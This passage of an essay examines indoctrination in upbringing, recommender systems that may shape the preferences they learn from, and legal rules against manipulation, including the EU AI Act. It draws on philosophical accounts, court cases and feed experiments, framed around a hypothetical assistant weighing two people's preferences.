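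In the parents' defence, a six-year-old who believes her mother about God also believes her about germs, and her mother is usually right, so trusting her is fairly reasonable. Hand's worry about resistance to evidence also depends on what happens later. If Ruth spent her twenties reading both theologians and their critics, her belief may now rest on arguments, even if it began in trust. People with opposed values will also disagree about what is reasonably open to dispute. Some believers think the evidence for their religion is decisive, and some people still dispute climate science.

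Hand's exemption for basic morality is also controversial. He argues that people are roughly equal in strength, have limited sympathy for strangers and compete for scarce goods, so they would often come into conflict without shared rules. White imagines a clever pupil who accepts all this but points out that society will not collapse if he steals some sweets. Hand answers that the argument is a reason to become an honest person, and that faking honesty all one's life is hard and would appeal only to somebody indifferent to the harm done to others. If the argument fails, then by Hand's own test even teaching children not to steal would be hard to distinguish from indoctrination. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* argues that it does fail, and that a teacher who relies on it may indoctrinate pupils without meaning to.

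### Open futures and whole ways of life

*The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, concerns what adults owe a child, whatever they call their methods. He argued that a child holds some rights "in trust", meaning that she can't exercise them until she grows up but adults can violate them now. A baby can't yet walk down the street, for instance, but somebody who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. Parents who prepare a child for only one way of life likewise take away choices that belong to the adult she will become. This applies to Tom as much as to Ruth, because a boy whose parents taught him only activism would lose those choices too.

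No upbringing keeps every option open, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin isn't spending them on gymnastics. Feinberg suggested that parents should be guided by the child's own natural tendencies, but as Mortimer points out, she didn't choose those any more than she chose anything else about herself. Millum's *No right to an open future* concludes that no such distinctive right exists. Where claims made in its name are justified, Millum argues, they rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Those interests and rights would still protect her from an upbringing that left her helpless, but they would not tell us how many options are enough.

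In a 2006 book on justice in upbringing, Matthew Clayton argues that parents should not enrol their child in a comprehensive doctrine, a view about what makes life as a whole worth living, however many options she still has. A liberal state may not enrol its citizens in a church, even if they are free to leave, because they disagree reasonably about religion and did not choose to be under the state's power. Clayton thinks parents are in a similar position, because their child did not choose them, can't leave, and may grow up to reject their beliefs. On this view, parents who baptise a baby and raise her as a Catholic treat her life as theirs to direct, even if she is later free to leave the Church and never wants to. The same is true of parents who raise a child as a committed atheist.

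Clayton allows parents to teach their children justice. Tom's parents could therefore say that they taught him what we owe to future generations, which is a matter of justice, while Ruth's parents enrolled her in a religion. Ruth's parents could answer that helping the poor abroad is also a matter of justice, and that Tom learned a whole outlook on nature and progress along with his duties. To exempt only one family, we would have to decide what justice requires.

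Defenders of religious upbringing think the comparison with the state is mistaken because parents share their lives with their children. A mother who hid what she lives for would be withholding something valuable from her daughter. William Galston argues that a free society should make room for deep differences, including communities that don't prize self-examination. He thinks parents have their own interest in raising children according to what they believe gives life meaning. He also believes that having no deep convictions is a greater danger to children in modern societies than believing something too deeply.

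Galston limits parents' power by requiring that members of a community be really able to leave it. They must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be capable of living in some other way. This requirement is close to Feinberg's concern but demands much less. Galston asks whether Ruth could leave, whereas Feinberg would also ask how much her upbringing had narrowed the lives she could lead.

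Shelley Burtt goes further and argues that a comprehensive education, which consistently guides children towards a particular religious or moral ideal, can help them become autonomous. A person needs some convictions to think critically about how to live, and a tradition gives her those along with practice in arguing about them. It can also help her resist advertising and her friends' opinions. A child taught a little about many traditions may end up adopting whichever view she heard most recently. Burtt's argument seems right about many religious families, although it depends on whether the tradition allows argument about its own foundations. Critics can ask whether a girl who is allowed to debate what a commandment means may also say she doubts that it came from God.

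### Three cases in American courts

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until sixteen. They objected that high school would encourage worldly ambition and competition, and would take teenagers away from the community while they were learning to be part of it. Wisconsin argued that the parents were denying their children an education that some would need if they left the community. The Supreme Court sided with the parents, holding that the state had not shown that one or two more years of school justified such a burden on their religion. It also noted that the Amish trained their teenagers well for adult life as farmers and homemakers.

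Justice William Douglas dissented in part in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* because the Court had considered only what the parents wanted. One of the three teenagers had testified that she shared her parents' beliefs, but nobody had asked the other two. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) tests Feinberg's right against the case, in which a fifteen-year-old lost the chance to decide about her own education. Asking her would have been better, though her answer would also have come from her upbringing.

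In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a set of school readers. They thought that reading stories involving magic, evolution and reversed sex roles day after day would draw their children away from the Bible. One mother testified that she did not want her children to make critical judgements where the Bible gives the answer. To the school's defenders, shielding children in this way was the improper influence, because it would keep them from learning to think about views unlike their own. A federal appeals court ruled for the school. It held that reading the books did not violate the children's rights, since nobody had required them to affirm or deny a belief or to take part in a religious practice.

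Parents won a similar dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). A Maryland school board had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for young pupils and stopped letting parents withdraw their children from the lessons. *U.S. Supreme Court says Constitution guarantees parents the right to opt out* (2025), published by BJC, a Baptist group that campaigns for religious liberty, reports that the majority considered the stories "hostile" to the parents' beliefs and coercive to their children. The dissenting justices thought shielding children was the greater danger. According to Religion News Service, they wrote that "simply being exposed to beliefs contrary to your own" violates nobody's rights, and that children need practice living in a multicultural society.

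The Supreme Court voted six to three to grant the parents a preliminary injunction, as Bomboy (2025) explains in *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*. The Court found that the parents were likely to win, so the school has to let their children opt out of the storybooks while the case continues. The majority expressed no view on the books' educational value.

The parties in these cases mostly agreed on the facts. In Maryland, both sides knew which books the teachers would read aloud. One side described the readings as pressure on small children who trust their teachers, and the other as exposure to the lives of other families. The argument about trust is good, but it applies at least as strongly at home, where children trust the adults even more and spend more time with them.

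American courts don't need to resolve this, because they are deciding how far the government may interfere with religion, not which influences corrupt a child's preferences. So a ruling for the parents doesn't show that their own influence was innocent. The assistant also couldn't treat the courts' distinction as neutral, because it depends on whether the parents' reasons are religious. In *Yoder*, the Supreme Court contrasted the Amish with Henry David Thoreau, whose withdrawal to Walden Pond it called philosophical and personal rather than religious. If Tom's parents had kept him out of school to protect him from consumerism, they could not have relied on the ruling as Ruth's parents might have.

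### What opposed parents could both reject

Even so, writers on both sides of these debates draw some of the same limits. Galston's conditions for leaving rule out brainwashing, and Clayton could hardly permit it. Neither side would defend parents who did the following:

- They told their daughter that strangers would hurt her, knowing it was false, so that she would never talk to anyone outside the group.
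- They lied to her for years about plain facts, for example that a brother who had left was dead.
- They punished her for asking questions, or threatened to put her out on the street if she doubted.

These acts are wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with missions or the climate. They also resemble the lies, concealment and sabotage of clear thinking that people with different values can recognise when they are done to an adult. But a child usually can't say what she would have wanted to know, so the test has to be whether her parents deliberately kept her from finding things out.

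Beyond that, the two sides disagree again about cases like Ruth's and Tom's. Ruth's parents sincerely warned her about hell, Tom's sincerely warned him about floods and famine, and both children had nightmares. The two sides will also disagree about how early children should meet people who think differently, and how one-sided a truthful upbringing may be.

People also disagree about the penalties for leaving a community. Some Amish communities shun adults who break the vows they made at baptism. Members can say they joined as adults who knew the rules. Critics can say that a young woman who would lose her whole family by leaving isn't free to go. Families of environmental campaigners can do something similar, less formally, by refusing to speak to a son who takes a job with an oil company.

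Suppose the assistant applies a strict filter, such as discounting any preference that adults gave a child by means other than evidence and argument. It must then discount both Ruth's wish to support the missions and Tom's wish to support the climate campaign, because their parents used the same praise, disappointment and stories. If it discounts only one, it is judging the cause, not the method. If it discounts both, the money will go to other things they want, such as a bigger pension or a new kitchen. But Ruth may want a bigger pension because her grandmother taught her to save in the same way that her parents taught her to give, and few people would call that indoctrination.

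A milder filter, which screens only for fear, enforced isolation and deliberate lies, allows both gifts, given what is known about Ruth's and Tom's childhoods. It could still treat them differently if one of them had been lied to. If Tom learned that his parents had invented the story of a cousin who drowned in a flood, the assistant would have a reason to ask him again about the campaign. If Ruth's parents had invented a martyred missionary, it would have the same reason to ask her again about her gift.

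## Do recommender systems manipulate the preferences they learn from?

Parents and advertisers usually know what they want a person to become or to buy. The software behind Ruth's and Tom's feeds has no such plan, but it chooses much of what they see every day and infers their preferences from how they respond. If the feed changes what Ruth wants, the software is then inferring her preferences from responses it helped to shape.

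### How the loop works

For a feed like Ruth's, the process runs as follows.

1. The system predicts how likely Ruth is to click on, like or keep watching each of many posts. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.
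2. It shows her the posts with the best predictions.
3. The posts affect her. She may learn something, get angry, or follow a new account.
4. She responds to the next posts as the slightly different person she now is, and the system treats her responses as evidence of her preferences.
5. The system updates its predictions and starts again.

Suppose that in January a recommender system shows Ruth 10 videos about mission hospitals and she watches 2 of them. In February it shows her 40, and she watches 8, which is the same rate. Her interest hasn't changed, but an assistant that read her viewing history might conclude that it had quadrupled. By June she is watching 24 out of 40. Her rate has tripled, which may be because the videos changed her interests or because the system became better at picking the ones she likes.

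Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe this as a general difficulty. When a system's predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned more about its users, the users have changed on their own, or the system has trained them into habits that raise its score. They add that a system can improve its predictions by making people more predictable, which researchers have shown in simulations. If Ruth came to watch only hospital videos, for example, the system's predictions would rarely be wrong.

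### Three things a click can mean

When a feed gets someone to watch more of something, at least three different things may have happened.

The recommender system may have exploited an impulse the user already had. Tom, for example, can't look away from videos of strangers shouting at each other, although he wishes he had never seen one. The system may instead have revealed a taste the user didn't know about. Ruth had never heard Georgian choral singing until a clip appeared in her feed, and she loved it immediately. Or the system may have created a new taste. Tom had no interest in expensive watches, but after seeing hundreds of videos about them, he wants one.

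The filter proposal should treat these three cases differently. Ruth's new taste is a good reason to show her more choir videos. The shouting videos Tom watches are a poor guide to what he wants, and his wish for a watch raises the same doubts as a desire that came from advertising. But all three cases produce the same record, in which the system showed someone a kind of video and they watched it.

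*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates part of the problem with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will move it out of reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he could more safely assume that she wanted more.

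Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as her real ones. A visit to the platform has two phases. In the first, system 2 still benefits from the posts. After each post it wants to continue with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. In the second phase, system 2 no longer wants to continue, but the user stays for as long as each post tempts system 1, which happens with probability *p*. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average.

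If each post is worth *v* to system 2 in the first phase and nothing in the second, and the time it takes is always worth *W*, then on average:

length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Let *v* be 2 and *W* be 1. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0, Ruth looks at 10 posts on average and gains 10 units of benefit. Suppose the company first makes the posts more rewarding to her reflective side, raising *q* to about 0.93. She now looks at 14 posts and gains 14 units. Suppose it instead leaves *q* at 0.9 and makes the posts more moreish, raising *p* to 0.8. She again looks at 14 posts but gains only 6 units, because she spends the last four wishing she had stopped. The company sees visits of 14 posts in both cases. If it keeps raising *p*, her visits get longer until *p* reaches about 0.91, where she looks at 20 posts and gains nothing.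 If *p* goes any higher, she quits the platform altogether, which the company would not expect if it assumed that longer visits meant happier users.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, and it still goes wrong because it assumes that people do what they want to do. So replacing an advertising company with a charity would not solve the problem by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues think a platform could do better by modelling the conflict within its users and collecting even a little evidence besides engagement.

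The model is limited here because its users' preferences never change. It shows that the length of a visit can't distinguish an exploited impulse from a satisfied preference, but distinguishing a revealed taste from a created one is even harder. Timing might help, since Ruth watched her first choir clip to the end and Tom skipped his first thirty videos about watches, but a taste that develops slowly isn't necessarily the result of manipulation. People often need time to learn to enjoy opera, and nobody would say that a patient friend who kept playing it had manipulated them.

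Counting system 2's preferences as the real ones is also a normative assumption. Tom may enjoy comedy harmlessly but think, on reflection, that it wastes time a campaigner can't spare. It isn't obvious that an assistant should favour his reflective judgement over his enjoyment.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

An experiment can show what a feed does to a group of people, which a click record can't. Some of the best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some consenting users' usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both and less uncivil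 content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, these did not change attitudes either.

Later research on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, complicates this picture. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned people to one feed or the other for several weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change the order of posts (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024).

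| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | What they measured, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram users | Usual feed or chronological feed | Political attitudes and polarisation, up to three months after the start |
| Milli and colleagues, February 2023 | 806 Twitter users | Ten tweets from each feed | Feelings, and whether users wanted more such tweets, straight after each tweet |
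| Gauthier and colleagues, summer 2023 | 4,965 X users | Algorithmic feed or chronological feed | Opinions, party loyalty and feelings about the parties, after seven weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues, summer 2024 | 1,256 X users | More or fewer hostile political posts, or no change | Emotions and warmth towards the other party, during a week of altered feeds and just after it |

Milli and colleagues asked whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they would have chosen deliberately. The tweets it selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's selection very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets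 lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm on. For political tweets at least, this looks like Kleinberg's moreish content. It is evidence that the feed exploited an impulse, but the study can't show whether anyone's preferences changed, because each reaction came seconds after the tweet.

Piccardi and colleagues studied a longer-term effect by changing people's feeds on X for a week. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of these attitudes down the feeds of one group and added such posts to the feeds of another. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who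 saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but that difference had disappeared by the end-of-study survey. Two degrees is a small shift, though the researchers estimate that American partisans took about three years to grow that much colder towards each other. The researchers did not check whether the shift lasted beyond the study.

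The trial by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a real company's algorithm changes what people think. Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on dislike of the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

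By contrast, people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person follows. So the algorithm's influence can continue after someone turns it off. This may also explain why the 2020 experiments, which only turned the algorithm off, found so little effect.

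The explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers compared two groups who had started with different feeds, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The quarter who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

If the explanation is right, relying on a user's deliberate choices can mislead an assistant. Following an account looks far more deliberate than lingering on a video. But suppose Tom follows an activist because the algorithm showed him her posts forty times. The assistant will treat the follow as a considered choice, and switching to the "unfiltered" feed will not reveal his baseline preferences, because that feed now includes her posts too.

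None of these studies measured values, meaning what people think is worth wanting in life. The closest measure was the ranking of policy priorities in Gauthier's trial, where people on the algorithmic feed gave more weight to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The studies also did not measure whether participants welcomed the changes. Ashton and Franklin point out that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, so detecting a change is not enough to show that anything went wrong.

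Ruth and Tom could disagree about what went wrong on X. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. A liberal might say that it had replaced reporting with propaganda, while a conservative might say that people were finally hearing what the press had left out. The experiment shows that the feed changed opinions, but not which description is correct.

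### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

If an X employee had picked posts by hand to make people more conservative, most people would call it manipulation. Gauthier and colleagues did not show that anyone did this. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement could favour one side because that side's posts get more replies. So we have to ask whether manipulation requires intention.

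Some accounts of manipulation imply that it doesn't require intent. Klenk, for instance, holds that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so whether someone was manipulated depends on what happened to them, not on what anyone intended. A practical argument against requiring intent is that it would let a company escape the charge of manipulation by having software choose the posts and not looking too closely at the results.

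This view may count too much as manipulation. A run of rainy weekends can turn someone into a keen reader, but the weather doesn't manipulate her. A defender can answer that the rain didn't fall because of its effect on her, whereas a post appears in Ruth's feed because the system predicts that it will hold her attention. If it had held her attention less well, she would have seen a different post. Selecting posts for their effect on her is a lot like having an aim, even if no mind has that aim.

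A recommender system aims to get a user's attention, not to change what she wants. If it picks only the post she is most likely to click next, any change in her preferences is a by-product. But if a company trains it to maximise her engagement over a year, it can score better by turning her into someone who engages more, so changing her becomes part of how it succeeds. Systems trained in these two ways might show her the same video tonight. If manipulation depends on this difference, whether the system manipulated her would depend on details of the training that neither she nor her assistant can see.

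A second answer is that a feed only does something like manipulation. Ashton and Franklin say that manipulation might be described as a *deliberate* change of preferences by an outside party, and Noggle's and Renzo's accounts also refer to what the influencer is trying to do. On this view, we can still criticise the feed, but we should not call what it does manipulation. This is a defensible way to use the word, but it creates a problem for the filter proposal. A filter that screened only for manipulators would accept every preference the feed produced, including ones it would have discounted if a person had chosen the same posts in the same order.

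On the third answer, whether a recommender system manipulates depends on whether the people who built it were careless. On Klenk's account, a person manipulates if he chooses a method for its effect and disregards whether it shows the target her reasons. Engineers who rank posts by watch time seem to fit this description, because a post can hold people's attention without giving them a reason for anything. They would fit it less well if they checked whether users were glad to have seen the posts and changed the ranking when users weren't. On this answer, someone could have done better. The answer also becomes more convincing with time, because a company could perhaps plead ignorance when it first ranked posts by engagement, but it can't after reading its own tests and studies such as Milli's.

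Carelessness seems the best basis for blaming a company. But the first answer is closer to what the assistant needs when deciding how much weight to give Ruth's preference, because it concerns what the feed did to her.

### What courts and regulators have found

Courts and regulators have mostly asked whether platforms have an addictive design, avoiding the word "manipulation". In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury did not have to find that anyone intended to harm her. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* explains that she complained about the platforms' design, not the posts. That mattered because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Both companies are appealing.

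Other American cases have produced fewer findings than their size suggests. In August, an appeals court allowed thousands of similar lawsuits to go ahead, without ruling that the companies did anything wrong. Days earlier, a New Mexico judge had found that Meta created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, Meta settled with most US states for $17 billion, ending the trial before a verdict, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In a second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled with both plaintiffs by the end of October, leaving Snapchat's owner as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The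 companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, announced preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling, which keeps rewarding users with new content, could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Meta's Instagram and Facebook. By September neither company had offered anything that would let the Commission close its cases, a Commission spokesperson said at a press briefing (Eunews, 2026).

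On 6 November the Commission issued preliminary findings on this loop. It said that the more a user interacts with one kind of video on TikTok, the more of that kind the "For You" feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness or body image, and that the feed continues to do so after users say they aren't interested. According to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, a Romanian report, the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using watch time to recommend videos and give more weight to users' preferences. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can still respond to the findings or offer changes.

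These decisions concern compulsive use and damage to mental health, especially in children, and none of them established that a feed had corrupted anyone's preferences. When asked about radicalisation, a Commission official said that the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, according to the Armenian report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (mitk.am, 2026). Ruth and Tom can both support such findings because they agree that eating disorders are bad. But this object-level agreement wouldn't help them judge a feed that had made one of them more devoted to a cause.

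Giving more weight to what users say they want may not be neutral. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted more like them. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, a feed that follows Ruth's stated wishes could protect her from her own impulses but also leave her hearing less from people like Tom.

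### A feed that users know about but cannot inspect

Ruth knows that software chooses the posts she sees, but she can't find out why a particular post appeared tonight or what she would have seen instead. Although X published its source code in 2023, she couldn't tell from the code alone which prediction about her had put the post there.

On the hidden-influence account, whether a feed manipulates its user depends on what she has to be aware of. If she only needs to know that software personalises the feed, hardly any feed manipulates an informed adult, but if she has to be able to find out what is affecting a particular decision, almost every feed does. The second reading seems better, because someone who knows that a few guests at a dinner are being paid to praise the wine still doesn't know which praise to ignore. Piccardi's participants had installed an extension and agreed to take part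 in an experiment, yet 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The 74% includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice, so it is only weak evidence that people miss such changes.

Ashton and Franklin deny that manipulation requires secrecy. Following the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, they hold that a person can be manipulated even if she knows about the influence and how it works. If so, a label on the feed would not rule out manipulation.

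On the trickery account, the danger is that a feed gives people false beliefs about the world outside it. If half the posts Tom sees are about floods, he may come to think half the country is talking about them. Knowing that the feed is personalised should make him correct for this, but he can't tell by how much.

On the pressure account, little that recommender systems do counts as manipulation, except perhaps sending notifications that keep calling a user back, which resembles nagging. The bypassing account fits recommender systems better than it fits most everyday influence, if people really do scroll on autopilot. Noggle's newer account, on which manipulation can work through weakness of will, fits the second phase of Kleinberg's model almost exactly, because the user keeps going after deciding she would rather stop.

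People who stay with a personalised feed have not necessarily accepted it. The Digital Services Act gives TikTok users the right to a feed without personalisation, but only 0.2% of them choose it, according to a Commission official cited by mitk.am. Nearly everyone may like the personalised feed, but people also tend to stay with the default, as employees do with pension plans. Even a user who happily chose personalisation did not agree to every change it might make in her.

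Tom knows whether he meant to stop scrolling at ten o'clock, so if he says he did, the assistant can ignore the two hours that followed. But it can't find out by asking him whether he would think differently about a war if his feed had shown him other posts, because he doesn't know.

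## Can opposed parties agree on a written rule without agreeing on a definition?

Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, but the European Union has banned some forms of it, and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have written rules against it for their models. If Ruth and Tom could accept the same written rule, the filter proposal might not require a shared definition.

### Two kinds of agreement

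Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with different world views support the same principle, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Suppose Ruth supports a ban on manipulative AI only because she fears that climate campaigners will get the best systems first. If her church gets them instead, she loses her reason to support the ban. But if she supports it because she believes manipulation is a form of bearing false witness, she has the same reason to keep it whichever side has the best systems.

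In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein quotes Rawls on an incident from the Second World War. A Lutheran pastor told the troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese fire. Rawls rebuked him because he assumed the pastor knew this was false and because he thought Christian doctrine should not serve that purpose. Sunstein thinks the pastor showed contempt for the soldiers and also committed a desecration. A devout soldier could object mainly to the desecration and an atheist mainly to the contempt, and both would want chaplains to stop saying such things. They might disagree if the pastor had believed what he said. The devout soldier might then think him merely mistaken, while the atheist might still object to anyone using religion to make men fight.

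In the 1990s Sunstein proposed a less demanding model, which he calls incompletely theorised agreement. People often agree about a particular case or a modest rule without agreeing on a theory that would justify it. Some people want to protect endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, others because a rare plant may yield a medicine. They can support the same law without ever discussing their reasons.

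Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Constitution-makers rely on this when they guarantee equality. Ruth and Tom could both sign a rule that no AI system may manipulate anyone, because each is thinking of the other side's fundraisers, but they would agree on little more than the word "manipulate". They would agree on much more if they signed a rule that an advertised price must include every compulsory fee.

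New techniques are hard to judge under either model. People in an overlapping consensus share a principle they can apply, but, as Waldron warned, their different reasons for accepting it may lead them to apply it differently. People with an incompletely theorised agreement can only compare the new technique with earlier cases. For example, a chatbot that remembers ten years of someone's confessions is a bit like both an old friend and a confidence trickster, and the earlier cases may not settle which comparison to use.

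### Naming the troubling feature

Anne Barnhill argued in 2022 that we often don't need an agreed definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she advises people working on practical problems to find the feature of an influence that "sparks the charge of manipulation" and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem.

Barnhill's approach helps with the case of Tom, whose friends openly shamed him. The hidden-influence and pressure accounts contradict each other about whether that was manipulation. Defenders of both can still agree that the friends hid nothing and that Tom would face their contempt if he gave less. They can then discuss whether friends may do that.

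We can try the same approach on cases from the opening of Sunstein's book. A beach hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. A guest who chooses it over a $250 hotel with no extra fees has paid $40 more by trying to save $50. The troubling feature is the hidden cost, which Ruth and Tom would both object to. In another case, a father who wants his adult daughter to visit reminds her how long he spent raising her and says he may not live much longer. The feature here is his appeal to her guilt about a debt, and identifying it doesn't settle whether she owes him a visit. In a third, a city makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out if they want to save money. The feature is reliance on inertia, which Tom may think is a minor drawback if it reduces pollution. Someone who doubts the need for clean energy may disagree.

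Following Barnhill's advice ends disputes that are only about the word "manipulation". If people disagree about guilt, pollution or what children owe their parents, they can at least see that their dispute is about that.

Sunstein needs a definition because he proposes a legal right against manipulation, but he thinks it can be approximate. He doubts that any single definition covers every case, and he offers two different accounts. He also rejects moralised definitions, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for her own good. According to the encyclopedia, his right covers only certain forms of manipulation, so his definition only has to identify the forms that governments should regulate. He works out how the right would apply to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", meaning deliberate obstacles such as those that make a subscription hard to cancel.

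Sunstein's limited right is probably easier to accept than a general one, because it would not let a daughter sue her father over a guilt trip. But legislators would still have to choose which forms of manipulation it covers, and they would presumably start with those that hardly anyone defends.

### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI practice only if all of the following hold:

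1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
4. The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
5. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
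6. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Suppose a fraudulent charity's AI system phones Ruth in the voice of a nurse she has met and falsely tells her that a mission hospital will close on Friday without her help. She sends her rent money and loses her flat. This seems to meet every condition of the ban, and so would a similar case in which the system phoned Tom about an invented flood. If Ruth had sent only $20 that she could easily spare, the ban might well not apply to the same lie, because the harm was so small. Other laws, such as those against fraud, could still apply. The ban also covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to Ruth's parents or Tom's friends.

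The second element draws on several accounts of manipulation. "Subliminal" techniques fit the bypassing and hidden-influence accounts, and "deceptive" ones fit the trickery account. "Manipulative" is a separate category, so the drafters banned manipulation without defining it.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They describe manipulation as mostly covert, undermining people's autonomy and often exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. They describe persuasion as transparent. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it and choose freely. This distinction is close to the hidden-influence account but, like Rudinow's account, also considers people's weaknesses. Anyone applying it still has to decide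 which information is relevant, a difficulty it shares with Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition.

The word "purposefully" raises the question of what a machine's purpose is. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) examined the draft adopted by the European Parliament in June 2023, which used the same word. They suggest judging purpose by behaviour, using four conditions from Ashton. A system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains from it. A feed trained to keep Tom engaged for a year could meet these conditions even though none of its engineers wanted to change him. The Commission's guidelines also state that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for instance because people rated them highly during training.

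The fourth element is hard to define without circularity. Franklin and colleagues define an informed decision by four features, one of which is that no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique influenced it. But the ban identifies forbidden techniques partly by whether they impair informed decisions, so we would have to recognise manipulation before we could tell whether a decision was informed. Another feature is full comprehension of the relevant information, outcomes and alternatives, which few people who buy insurance could claim to have.

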